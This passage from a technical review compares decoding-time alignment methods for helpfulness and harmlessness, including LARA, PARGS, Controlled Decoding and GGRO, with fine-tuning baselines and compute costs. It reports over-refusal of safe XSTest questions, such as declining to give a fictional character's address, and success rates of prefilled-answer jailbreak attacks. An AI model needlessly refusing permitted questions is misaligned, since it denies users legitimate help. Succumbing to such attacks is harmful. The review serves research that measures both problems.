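| 0.25 | 0.75 (printed as 0.50) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The weights printed in the fourth row add up to 0.75, while those in every other row add up to 1, so the 0.50 is probably an error.

As intended, moving weight to the helpful reward raised helpfulness at every step, and harmlessness never rose on either set. But no weighted sum did as well as the joint reward model. The sum that matched the joint model's helpfulness of 0.67 scored only 0.43 on HarmfulQ, where the joint model scored 1.00. With 30 responses per score, the gap is 17 responses, far too many to be due to chance.

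The likely reason is that a fixed weight applies the same exchange rate to every request. Let a be how much higher the harmless reward scores a refusal than an answer, and b how much higher the helpful reward scores the answer. Ignoring the base model's probabilities, the sum favours the refusal when

w > b / (a + b)

If a dangerous question has a = 3 and b = 2, the model refuses for any w above 0.4. If another has a = 1 and b = 2, the model refuses only if w is above 0.67. An innocent question that sounds dangerous could have the same a and b as the second one, and then any weight that blocks one answer also blocks the other. A joint reward model can avoid this because it learns from both kinds of prompts, so it can score refusals highly after a dangerous request and poorly after an ordinary one.

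In the paper's examples, a harmlessness weight of 0.5 was enough to stop advice on buying stolen goods, but a question about the benefits of joining a neo-Nazi group needed 0.75. Because two reward models can score on different scales, equal weights give them equal influence only if their scores typically vary by about the same amount across candidates.

Huang and colleagues mention trainable weights and a piecewise function as alternatives to a fixed sum, but they tested neither. A piecewise function could, for example, use the harmless reward whenever it falls below some level and the helpful reward otherwise.

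### Adding prefix scores

Controlled Decoding has the same flexibility. To keep replies from getting longer, Mudgal and colleagues subtracted a length score from a score for overall quality, which covered helpfulness and harmlessness together. Their experiment shows how to add objectives, but it doesn't set a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The length reward for a response of T tokens is log(T/1024), and the scorer predicts its average value for the finished response. The decoder keeps the block with the highest

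V_quality − w · V_length

Because of the logarithm, doubling the expected length adds the same penalty, about 0.69w, whether a reply grows from 50 tokens to 100 or from 200 to 400. When a larger PaLM 2 model compared the guided replies with the base model's, the guided replies won less often with the length term. Either the judge favoured longer replies or some of the improvement needed the extra words, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

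### Matching the base model to the balance

A decoder can only choose from the options the base model produces, so a single base model may not suit every balance. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues tested this on summaries by guiding a fixed base model toward different balances between faithfulness and overall quality. The results stayed within a narrow range at every guidance strength, so they build a new base model for each balance before guiding it.

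Rewarded Soup, an existing method, tunes one model per objective and averages their weights in the proportions the user wants. Xie and colleagues show with a small example why this can miss the best compromise. Suppose a model has one adjustable number y, one reward is −(y − 1)² and the other is −4(y + 1)². The best values of y are 1 and −1, and their average is 0. But the second reward falls four times as fast away from its peak, so the best y when the two rewards count equally is −0.6.

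The paper's own method, Bone Soup, tunes each model on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one model could learn from a 60:40 mixture and the other from a 40:60 mixture. The best values for these two models are −0.45 and −0.71, which average −0.58, almost exactly the right answer.

The averaging proportions have to allow for the mixtures. If each model's main objective has a share m of its training reward and the user wants the first objective to have a share μ, the first model's proportion is

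(m + μ − 1) / (2m − 1)

With m = 0.8 and μ = 0.7, the proportion is 0.83. For a user who wants only the first objective, the method gives the first model a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of −0.33, so it extrapolates beyond the two tuned models instead of averaging them.

Value models for the objectives, weighted in the proportions the user chooses, then guide the merged model. To compare how well the methods balance helpfulness and harmlessness, Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume, the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

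| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Rewarded Soup | 6.053 |
| MOD, which mixes the predictions of separately tuned models | 6.220 |
| Bone Soup without guidance | 6.873 |
| Bone Soup with explicit guidance | 7.175 |

About two-thirds of the improvement over MOD came from the better base model, and the rest came from guidance during decoding. *Merge and Guide* is therefore only partly a decoding-time method. It first requires tuning a model with PPO for each objective, although changing the balance between objectives then requires no further training.

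Xie and colleagues also measured controllability, the share of pairs of settings in which both rewards change in the direction the user asked for. Bone Soup scored 0.964. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, and getting two of them wrong would give this score. Explicit guidance raised it to 1.000, which only matched what Rewarded Soup and MOD had already scored.

As a check on the reward models, GPT-4 compared responses from Rewarded Soup and from a guided version of Bone Soup with those of the original supervised model. The guided version offered better trade-offs at almost every point. But its win rates didn't always change in line with the requested weights, which Xie and colleagues attribute to differences between GPT-4's judgments and the reward models' scores.

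Training can also prepare a single base model for best-of-N selection. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, train a model to maximize the rewards of its responses after selection rather than before it. In their example, a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and another's is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. Ordinary training on the average of the two rewards produces a model that always responds with 0.5. Each user then gets a reward of 0.75, and best-of-N can't improve it because the responses are identical. If each user will choose the better of two responses, the best model spreads its responses evenly from 0 to 1. The reward for a single response then averages 0.67, but the reward for the better of two averages 0.83.

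The same pattern appeared on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter model. With best-of-4 selection, the new training gave better trade-offs between the helpful and harmless rewards than ordinary training on their weighted sum, but without selection it did no better. Larger reward models scored the results, so the gain was not limited to the reward models used in training.

### Deriving the weight from a limit on harm

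With all these methods, the user has to choose the weights, usually by trial and error. It may be easier to say how much harm is acceptable and calculate the weight from that. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this with a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm, each from its own model. They look for the policy π that maximises

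average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average c(x, y) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit on harm. This is the RLHF objective with one added condition, which they take from Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method.

The method, LARA, replaces the condition with a price κ on harm. The decoder's reward becomes

r_κ(x, y) = r(x, y) − κ · c(x, y)

For any fixed price, the best policy is the RLHF optimum for r_κ, written π_κ here. What remains is to find the price at which π_κ just meets the limit. That price minimises

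g(κ) = E_x[β log E_y[exp(r_κ(x, y)/β)]] + κτ

where E_x averages over prompts and E_y over the base model's responses. The first term is the soft value of a prompt before the response begins, averaged over prompts.

Minimising g works because each g(κ) is an upper bound on the objective that a policy within the limit can achieve, and the lowest of these bounds is exact, provided that some policy has an average cost strictly below τ. Each bound holds because a policy within the limit has an average cost of at most τ, so adding κ · (τ − average cost) to its objective can't lower the total, and g(κ) is the highest total that any policy can reach with this addition.

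The slope of g makes the minimum easy to find:

g′(κ) = τ − average cost of π_κ

The slope of g′ is the average variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative, so raising the weight on the cost never increases the average cost. If π_κ already meets the limit τ with a weight of zero, the weight stays at zero. Otherwise, a binary search can find the weight at which the average cost equals τ.

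For example, suppose the base model either complies with a request (r = 1, c = 1) or refuses (r = 0, c = 0), each with probability 1/2, and β is 0.25. The optimal policy complies with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − κ)/β))

With no penalty on harm, the model complies with harmful requests 98% of the time. If the limit is 10%, a penalty of 1 is too low, because the model still complies 50% of the time. A penalty of 2 cuts this to 2%, which is stricter than necessary. A penalty of 1.5 gives 12%, slightly over the limit, and the search settles on 1.55.

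With many prompts, Chittepu and colleagues estimate the price as follows:

1. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the two models score them for helpfulness and harm.
2. For a trial price, the program weights each response by exp(r_κ/β) and calculates the weighted average cost for each prompt.
3. If the average over all prompts is above the limit, the program raises the price. If it is below, the program lowers it.
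4. The program repeats the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and takes the 97.5th percentile of the resulting prices, to be cautious.

Every trial weight uses the same scored responses, so all 10,000 searches take about two minutes. The decoder uses r_κ in place of the original reward and is otherwise unchanged.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated weight on c approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. However, their bound contains exponentials of the rewards divided by β, so it is of little use for realistic samples. If r and c lie between −1 and 1, the weight can go up to 2, β is 1 and each prompt has 20 responses, the bound allows an error of more than 18,000 in the average value of c. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

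### What a stricter limit costs

Chittepu and colleagues tested different limits on Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20, choosing the response with the highest r_κ. Lower costs mean less harm.

| Limit on average cost | Price on harm | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
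| −5.00 | None found | |

The method met every achievable limit on harm. The weight on harm rose sharply at the strictest limits because the base model rarely writes anything much less harmful. At a weight of 17, the helpfulness reward hardly matters, and the decoder picks almost the least harmful response available. Users can see from the table when a stricter limit stops being worthwhile, which they couldn't learn from picking a weight by hand.

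The achieved cost was usually about 0.13 below the limit, so the decoder gave up slightly more helpfulness than necessary, possibly because the weight on cost is calculated for π_κ, which best-of-N only approximates. In the example with two answers, best-of-20 would almost always comply at any weight below 1 and almost always refuse at any weight above 1. At the calculated weight of 1.55, it would almost always refuse, although the limit allows 10% compliance. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect but may not remove it.

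The limit is also hard to interpret because the zero point of the cost is arbitrary, like that of a reward. A limit of −4 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the two base models started from different average costs. A developer would have to read responses at several limits before choosing one, much as they would when choosing weights.

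The limit applies to the average cost, so ninety-nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 95 would meet a limit of −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures. The weight on cost also depends on the calibration prompts, so it may be too low if real users ask more dangerous questions.

### LARA on whole responses and single tokens

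The main comparison used 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Separate 7-billion-parameter models scored the responses. With the calculated harm penalty of 0.6, best-of-20 had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harm of any method that left the model's weights unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which changes them, did better. Without the penalty, best-of-20's responses were very harmful. Raising the penalty to 2 made them less helpful and only slightly less harmful.

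For decoders that guide single tokens, the calculated weight on harmlessness is only a heuristic, because the theory concerns complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues tried it with ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q. According to the scoring models, all three produced less harmful but less helpful responses than the unguided model. CD-Q's responses were the least harmful, and they became steadily safer as the weight increased. This is consistent with CD-Q having been trained on prefixes, unlike the reward model in ARGS.

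By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness for best-of-20 hardly changed whether the weight was zero, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to treat the two qualities as one. Across all methods and weights, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. A judge with this tendency would miss a trade-off between the qualities. But the flat ratings could also mean that the weight changed the scoring models' scores more than it changed what a reader would notice, and the study had no human ratings that could decide between these explanations.

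## Value-guided decoding compared with fine-tuned models

In the LARA tests, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harm better than any method that left the model's weights unchanged. Other researchers report that guided decoding matches or beats fine-tuning. The strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers held equal and how well they tuned the competing model.

### What a fair comparison requires

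A convincing comparison meets five conditions:

- Both methods start from the same base model.
- Both learn from the same preference data. A guide whose reward model saw more comparisons has an advantage that has nothing to do with decoding.
- The judge is not the reward model that did the guiding, since guidance can exploit that model's errors.
- Both use the same amount of computation per response. A tuned model could spend the extra time that guidance takes on writing several responses and returning the best one.
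- The test scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because refusing more often can raise one score and lower the other.

Even then, a decoding method can look good just because the fine-tuned model it is compared with was badly tuned. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores over eight kinds of task, such as mathematics and writing, for small models before and after several kinds of preference tuning. Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.33 before tuning, 6.45 after DPO, 6.23 after PPO and 6.62 after SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. It scored only 2.12 after ORPO, which also needs no reference model.

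### Controlled Decoding at equal divergence

Mudgal and colleagues met most of the conditions. They applied PPO, DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with a different penalty) to PaLM 2-XXS, the same small model they guided. Every method used the same reward model, trained on HH-RLHF. DPO and IPO learned from fresh pairs of responses to each prompt, which the model in training wrote and the reward model ranked. The researchers trained each baseline several times to cover a range of KL divergences. They then measured how often each method's responses beat the base model's, using a larger model, PaLM 2-L, as the judge.

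On helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise guidance did little better than the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise CD-Q had a much higher win rate than PPO and IPO at the same KL divergence, but best-of-N did better still. On TL;DR, blockwise CD-Q also beat IPO, and best-of-N beat both.

The comparison at equal divergence was, if anything, unfair to blockwise guidance. PPO, DPO and IPO directly optimise the trade-off between reward and whole-response divergence, and the divergence reported for blockwise guidance is an upper bound. It is therefore hard to attribute its lead over PPO and IPO to the divergence measure. Best-of-N did even better without a value function, so the advantage seems to come from generating many candidates and selecting among them. The prefix scorer lets the decoder make selections before the response is complete.

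At equal divergence, the methods also use different amounts of computation, because a tuned model writes one response while blockwise guidance with K = 32 writes 32 versions of every block. PaLM 2-L judged the two qualities together, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare on each one. The test prompts came from Reddit conversations, which probably contain few requests as dangerous as those in HarmfulQ. Mudgal and colleagues warn that alignment techniques behaved inconsistently on safety in their work.

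### A prefix scorer on top of DPO

Mudgal and colleagues also used CD-Q to guide a model already tuned with DPO, without retraining the scorer. The combination matched blockwise CD-Q on the untuned model and narrowly beat it at higher divergences. It also needed fewer candidates (K), with 8 instead of 32 at a KL divergence of about 5.

The upper bound on the divergence explains these numbers. Each block adds at most 1.2 for K = 8 and 2.5 for K = 32, so a response of two blocks adds at most 2.4 or 5.0. The DPO model's divergence from the base model was already about 2.5, so guiding it with eight candidates brought the total to roughly 5. This sum is approximate because DPO's divergence was measured on different responses from those the guided model produces.

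Fine-tuning reduced the number of candidates the decoder needed for each response to a quarter. For anyone who can tune the model, this reduction is a better reason to combine the methods than the small gain in win rate.

Two further experiments gave both methods the same number of parallel candidates. The first rewarded response length. With 4, 8 or 16 candidates, blockwise CD-Q on the untuned model beat best-of-N on the DPO model, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Mudgal and colleagues conclude that blockwise CD-Q is strictly better than DPO even with a fixed budget. But length is an unusually easy reward, since a program can measure it exactly and CD-Q predicts it well. The second experiment used helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward that matters here, and applied both selection methods to the DPO model. At equal computation, with four candidates each, blockwise CD-Q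 and best-of-N did equally well, although blockwise CD-Q could still deliver the first words sooner.

### PARGS: three datasets, three different results

Rashid and colleagues write that PARGS performs similarly to strong fine-tuned baselines. They trained the reward models and the fine-tuned models on the same human comparisons for summaries and dialogue, and scored the results with a full-response reward model different from the one that guided PARGS. The table gives average rewards over 100 samples, with standard errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Best-of-N used ten responses.

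| Dataset and base model | Unguided | PARGS | DPO | PPO | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 2.36 | 0.81 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.88 | −0.79 | — | 0.17 |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.57 | — | 1.15 |

On TL;DR, PARGS achieved 98% of PPO's improvement over the unguided model. The two methods differ by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.30, so either could be ahead by about half a point. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary to PPO's in 56% of cases. If it judged 100 pairs, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. These results are good evidence that PARGS can come close to PPO on short summaries, but they are not evidence that it is better.

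On HH-RLHF, PARGS and DPO had nearly the same reward, but GPT-4 clearly preferred DPO. PARGS won 27% of the comparisons, tied 14% and lost 59%. It also lost to best-of-10, which selects among ten responses, by 53% to 36%. Best-of-10 had by far the highest reward, but DPO beat PARGS by a wider margin than best-of-10 did, so GPT-4's preferences do not support ranking best-of-10 well above DPO.

PARGS may have done worse on dialogue because the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the model it guided. For summaries, the reward model guided GPT-2 Large, a small model, so it could add relatively more.

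In a GPT-4 evaluation on UltraFeedback, PARGS beat DPO by 65% to 28%, with 7% ties. Six people also scored 20 pairs of answers for instruction-following, correctness and helpfulness, without knowing which method had produced each answer. PARGS won 12, tied 5 and lost 3. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the human ratings support the GPT-4 result. However, the DPO model scored lower than the unguided model.

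### How good were the DPO baselines?

On UltraFeedback, the DPO model scored 0.39 lower in reward than the model without DPO, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, which makes it a failed baseline, at least by that measure. The cause is hard to trace because the appendix of Rashid and colleagues describes DPO training only for the other two datasets. The name Zephyr-7B also refers to a chat model that had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. If that was the base model, a second round on the same data could easily have made it worse.

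One of the paper's examples shows how weak the baseline was. When asked how the Monkey King fought a vampire, the DPO model answered only that he did so in *Journey to the West*. PARGS generated a story in which he defeats a named demon and takes a magical sword that becomes one of his important weapons. The PARGS answer is inaccurate, since his weapon in the novel is a staff, but a judge who looks for detail will still prefer it.

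The DPO baseline on TL;DR also looks undertrained. DPO improved on the unguided model by about a third as much as PPO did, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO matched or beat PPO on the same kind of task. Rashid and colleagues trained DPO for one epoch (one pass through the data) with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They list a single configuration for each model. By contrast, they started the PARGS reward model from an existing reward model and trained it for a further epoch on partial responses.

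Results can depend heavily on settings. In a separate test on summaries, Rashid and colleagues varied the guidance strength of PARGS with ten candidate tokens. The average reward was −0.02 at a strength of 0.5, 3.88 at 1.5 and 2.0, and 2.65 at 2.5. A test at 0.5 alone would have suggested that PARGS does not work. DPO has a comparable setting, the penalty β, and a poor choice could make DPO look much less effective than it can be.

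A test by Rashid and colleagues gives no reason to prefer guidance over fine-tuning for variety, although tuned models are often said to lose it. *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, for example, lists mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing similar answers, among the weaknesses of fine-tuning. Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 50 UltraFeedback prompts and measured how much the responses overlapped. The overlap was 0.203 for PARGS, 0.206 for DPO and 0.230 for the unguided model, where lower means more varied. The difference between PARGS and DPO is smaller than the standard error.

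### Llama 3 and Qwen models: decoding from a DPO pair

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* compares guidance with DPO on more recent models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from the Qwen family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its decoder, AAD, follows the ratio between a DPO model and its untuned version, so it cannot replace fine-tuning. The comparison therefore measures how much decoding can improve a tuned model.

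The researchers trained each DPO model on 10% of the training data and scored responses with an "oracle" reward model trained on all of it. The table shows average oracle rewards for two of the four models. Argilla is a version of UltraFeedback. The row for emulated fine-tuning is equivalent to DeRa with λ = 4.

| Method | Argilla, Llama 8B | Argilla, Qwen 4B | HH-RLHF, Llama 8B | HH-RLHF, Qwen 4B |
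|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.72 | 0.70 | −1.13 | −0.53 |
| DPO | 2.55 | 1.37 | −1.08 | −0.49 |
| DPO with best-of-2 | 3.16 | 1.94 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 4.65 | 3.28 | −0.98 | −0.47 |
| AAD | 5.90 | 3.84 | −0.34 | −0.02 |

AAD had the highest average reward with all four models on all six datasets. Best-of-2 is the most informative comparison because it needs about as much computation as AAD. On HH-RLHF, the oracle scored AAD's response higher than best-of-2's in 59% to 64% of cases. The oracle ranked 70% of held-out pairs correctly, so its scores are only a rough guide to people's preferences.

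The plain DPO model was again a weak baseline on HH-RLHF. DPO raised the reward by at most 0.11 with any of the four models, and AAD beat the DPO model about as often as it beat the untuned one. The researchers trained on little data, using LoRA and a learning rate 50 times lower than Rashid and colleagues used. They also set β to 0.1, although their own test on Argilla showed that a weaker penalty gave higher rewards. Emulated fine-tuning with λ = 4 imitates training with β = 0.025, so part of its lead over DPO may come from a weaker penalty. A DPO model trained with β = 0.025 would have been a fairer comparison.

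A further experiment also suggests that the DPO models had room to improve. The researchers ran DPO again, with AAD's responses as the preferred answers and ordinary samples from the DPO model as the rejected ones. Even with plain decoding, the resulting model nearly closed the gap to one trained on the full dataset. Training can thus build the benefit of guidance into the weights, so that generating each response takes no more compute than usual.

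AlpacaEval's evaluator, an outside judge, usually agreed with the reward models. With models trained on the Skywork dataset, it preferred AAD to plain DPO in 73% to 77% of cases. With models trained on Nectar, another preference dataset, it preferred AAD in 76% of cases for both Llama models, but in only 54% for the larger Qwen model and 44% for the smaller one. A reward model trained on Nectar had preferred AAD 84% of the time for that smaller model, so a comparison based on it alone would have shown a large win for AAD instead of a slight loss.

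### GenARM and DPO

GenARM and DPO both learn a reward in the form of token probabilities, so comparing them on the same training data nearly isolates the effect of storing the preferences in a separate network instead of the base model.

Results from two other papers allow a rough estimate of how GenARM would score against DPO on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues found that GenARM scored 70.5% against ARGS, counting ties as half a win. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, PARGS scored 54.5% against ARGS and 34% against DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO would score about 70% against ARGS, about the same as GenARM. Assuming 100 prompts for each PARGS comparison, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 36% to 66% for GenARM's score against DPO. The two papers also used different judges and may have run ARGS differently. Parity is plausible, but a head-to-head test is much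 stronger evidence than this chain of three comparisons.

GenARM's advantage over DPO should be greatest when users want different balances between objectives. Even then, *PARM* points out that running one reward network per objective makes decoding take more computation, and that combining separately trained networks may not produce the balance the user asked for.

### Guiding models that are already aligned

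Most recent work on guidance starts from a chat model that its developer has already fine-tuned. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, guide instruction-tuned Llama models and mainly compare decoding methods with one another. They did not fine-tune a model on the same reward, so their results show what guidance adds to a fine-tuned model, not whether it could replace fine-tuning. They also test over-refusal and reasoning, which the comparisons above leave out.

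The GGRO method intervenes only where the base model is very uncertain about the next token. There, it uses the gradient of the reward model to estimate which token would raise the reward most, and inserts that token. The base model then continues until the next uncertain point. GGRO repeats this several times and keeps the segment with the highest reward. Unlike best-of-N, it can insert a token that the base model would hardly ever choose.

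The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The attacks are harmful requests from the HEx-PHI dataset, each followed by the prewritten beginning of a harmful answer. XSTest consists of safe questions that sound dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the HH-RLHF responses. Chunk search is the algorithm from weak-to-strong search, guided by a reward model.

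| Method | Successful attacks | Safe XSTest questions refused | HH-RLHF score | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MMLU-Pro (harder, many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
| Chunk search | 34.9% | 1.6% | 8.39 | 90.5% | 51.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

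With all four methods, the model resisted more attacks and also refused fewer safe questions. This is encouraging because DeAL's harmless reward had made a model less useful. The likely reason is that a general reward model scores a helpful answer above an unnecessary refusal, while one trained only on harmlessness is less likely to. Some refusals were still odd. For example, GGRO's model declined to give Minnie Mouse's home address instead of explaining that she is fictional.

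XSTest has 250 safe questions, so the model refused 15 without guidance, 9 with GGRO and only 1 with best-of-64. Lin and Zhang consider GGRO's extra refusals acceptable given its stronger defence against attacks. Whether they are acceptable depends on the users, because for people who rarely face attacks, best-of-64 gives nearly the same helpfulness score with hardly any refusals.

Guidance helped much less with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a weaker reward model. GGRO lowered the attack success rate from 67.8% to 59.4%, and best-of-64 lowered it only to 65.9%. The results in the table are therefore unlikely to hold for small models.

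Much of GGRO's advantage comes from the gradient. Without it, the method becomes best-of-N on segments, and the attack success rate on the larger model rises from 26% to 38%.

### Does guidance damage reasoning?

Guidance, like fine-tuning, can unintentionally weaken a model's other abilities. In their SP-PRM paper, Xie and colleagues tested guided decoders on GSM8K. ARGS lowered the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 54.0% to 45.5% and of a 3-billion-parameter one from 61.5% to 55.0%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test set of 200 problems, so neither drop alone is far outside what chance could produce. When ARGS used the SP-PRM reward model, the accuracies were 52.5% and 61.0%, close to those of the unguided models.

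Selecting longer pieces of text improved accuracy instead. With an ordinary reward model, chunk search reached 57.5% and 65.5%, and best-of-16 reached 63.5% and 70.5%. These results fit the earlier evidence that reward models score single tokens poorly. Arithmetic makes the problem worse because one wrong digit can make a whole solution incorrect.

Tokenwise guidance does not always hurt. In Lin and Zhang's tests, ARGS raised the larger model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 7 points but lowered the smaller model's by 2. The larger model was guided by a much stronger reward model, so the reward model's quality may matter as much as the size of the steps. Too much selection can also lower accuracy. As best-of-N drew more samples on MMLU-Pro, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. GGRO's accuracy, however, kept rising up to eight refinements per segment, the most tested.

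None of these experiments includes a model tuned for the same reasoning task. Liu, Han and colleagues made that comparison on GSM8K, and direct tuning performed far better than proxy-tuning.

### Which findings hold up across research groups

The most consistent finding is that best-of-N performs well. It beat the value-guided decoders of Mudgal and colleagues on dialogue and summaries, and GPT-4 ranked it above PARGS on two of three datasets. Xie and colleagues found that, with ordinary reward models and a 3-billion-parameter model, best-of-64 had a win-or-tie rate of 72% on HH-RLHF, compared with 68% for chunk search and 56% for ARGS. GGRO did better than best-of-64 on the larger Llama model, but by only 0.08 points on helpfulness.

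Several groups have also found that guiding decoding by blocks works better than guiding it by single tokens. In Rashid and colleagues' own test of CD-FUDGE on TL;DR, it gained only 0.43 over the unguided model, while DPO gained 0.92 and PPO 2.52. This agrees with the weak tokenwise results in the original Controlled Decoding paper.

PARGS has a more mixed record. In the later FaRMA paper, by much the same group, it again beat Controlled Decoding on TL;DR, but its reward gain over the base model was 0.58, compared with 2.47 in the first paper, though the two papers' rewards may be on different scales. In independent tests by Chittepu and colleagues, PARGS made responses less harmful but also less helpful, and a single combined score could have hidden the loss of helpfulness.

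### The comparisons in one table

The table lists the guided model's result first. Pairs joined by a dash are the percentages of wins for each side, without ties, and "—" means that the comparison gives no such score. TL;DR tests summaries, so harmlessness hardly applies. The last row compares the guided chat model with the same model unguided, so it tests the effect of adding guidance to a fine-tuned model.

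| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Single overall score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAL and RLHF, Dolly 3B | 0.53 vs 0.70 | 0.83 vs 0.80 | — | About 30 responses per score; unequal computation |
| LARA with best-of-20 and Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF had the better trade-off | Safe RLHF had the better trade-off | — | Unequal computation |
| Blockwise CD-Q and PPO or IPO, HH-RLHF reward | — | — | CD-Q ahead at equal KL | Unequal computation |
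| Blockwise CD-Q and IPO, TL;DR | — | — | CD-Q ahead at equal KL | Unequal computation |
| PARGS and PPO, TL;DR | — | — | 56–44 | Difference within chance |
| PARGS and DPO, TL;DR | — | — | 59–40 | DPO probably undertrained |
| PARGS and DPO, HH-RLHF | — | — | 27–59 | One DPO configuration |
| PARGS and DPO, UltraFeedback | — | — | 65–28 | DPO model worse than the unguided one |
| GenARM and DPO, HH-RLHF | — | — | About even | Indirect estimate from two papers |
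| AAD and DPO with best-of-2, HH-RLHF | — | — | AAD ahead in 59% to 64% of cases | Judge trained on the same dataset; DPO hardly changed the model |
| GGRO and unguided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.75 vs 8.03 | 26.2% vs 54.0% of attacks succeeded | — | No model tuned on the same reward |

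## What guidance costs and how it goes wrong

In many of the comparisons with fine-tuning, the guided model used more computation per answer than the fine-tuned one. How much more depends mainly on how a method obtains its values. Even with the extra computation, small errors in the values can add up over a long answer, and strong guidance can exploit errors in the reward.

### The work behind each token

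A fine-tuned model makes one forward pass, a single run through the network, for each token it writes. In their keyword experiment, Huang and colleagues set k = 10 and l = 32, so DeAL generates up to 320 lookahead tokens and scores 10 texts before it chooses each token. A 100-token answer therefore needs up to 32,000 extra tokens, though the actual number is somewhat lower because a lookahead stops if the response ends. For an answer of the same length, best-of-10 generates 1,000 tokens and scores 10 texts in total.

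DeAL also makes the user wait longer. Best-of-10 can write its ten responses in parallel, so a 100-token answer takes about 100 steps. DeAL can also run its ten lookaheads in parallel, but they have to finish before it can choose each token. With lookaheads of up to 32 tokens, the same answer takes up to 3,200 steps. At 20 milliseconds per step, the wait grows from two seconds to at most about a minute. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeAL slows decoding and suggest running the lookaheads on a model that needs less compute.

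A prefix scorer needs no lookahead. Rashid and colleagues estimate its cost from the sizes of the models. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so scoring k candidates adds this multiple of the base model's own work:

k × (parameters of the scorer) / (parameters of the base model)

When PARGS scores k = 10 candidates per token with a scorer of about 0.3 billion parameters, scoring takes about 0.47 times as much compute as running the base model for Llama 2 7B, and 4.3 times as much for GPT-2 Large. Scoring adds little compute only when the scorer is much smaller than the base model, and PARGS did worse than DPO on dialogue with that pairing.

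These estimates assume that the scorer can reuse its earlier work. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) explains that a model that reads only from left to right can store its computations for the earlier text and process only the new token, because the new token doesn't change them. DeBERTa, the scorer in PARGS, reads in both directions and has to process the whole text again each time. For a 100-token answer, ignoring the prompt, it reads 50,500 tokens instead of 1,000. With Llama 2 7B as the base model, the extra work is then about 24 times the base model's own, so the estimate of 0.47 applies to a left-to-right scorer of the same size, not to DeBERTa.

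Caching saves less in DeAL. The count of 320 tokens already includes the saving from storing the base model's computations for the prefix. DeAL could also reuse most of one lookahead. The greedy continuation of the chosen token begins with the most probable next token, so it already contains all but the last token of that candidate's lookahead at the next step. Reusing it would reduce the 320 tokens to 289.

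The computation needed for implicit values doesn't depend on k, since each of the two small models scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models adds 20% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter base model. Blockwise selection generates as much text as best-of-N with the same number of candidates. The table gives the totals for a 100-token answer.

| Method | Tokens from the base model | Other work | Base-model steps in sequence |
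|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 100 | None | 100 |
| Implicit values | 100 | 100 passes through each small model | 100 |
| PARGS, k = 10 | 100 | 1,000 scores | 100 |
| Best-of-10 | 1,000 | 10 scores | 100 |
| Blockwise, ten candidates of 25 tokens | 1,000 | 40 scores | 100 |
| DeAL, k = 10, l = 32 | Up to 32,100 | 1,000 scores | Up to 3,200 |

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

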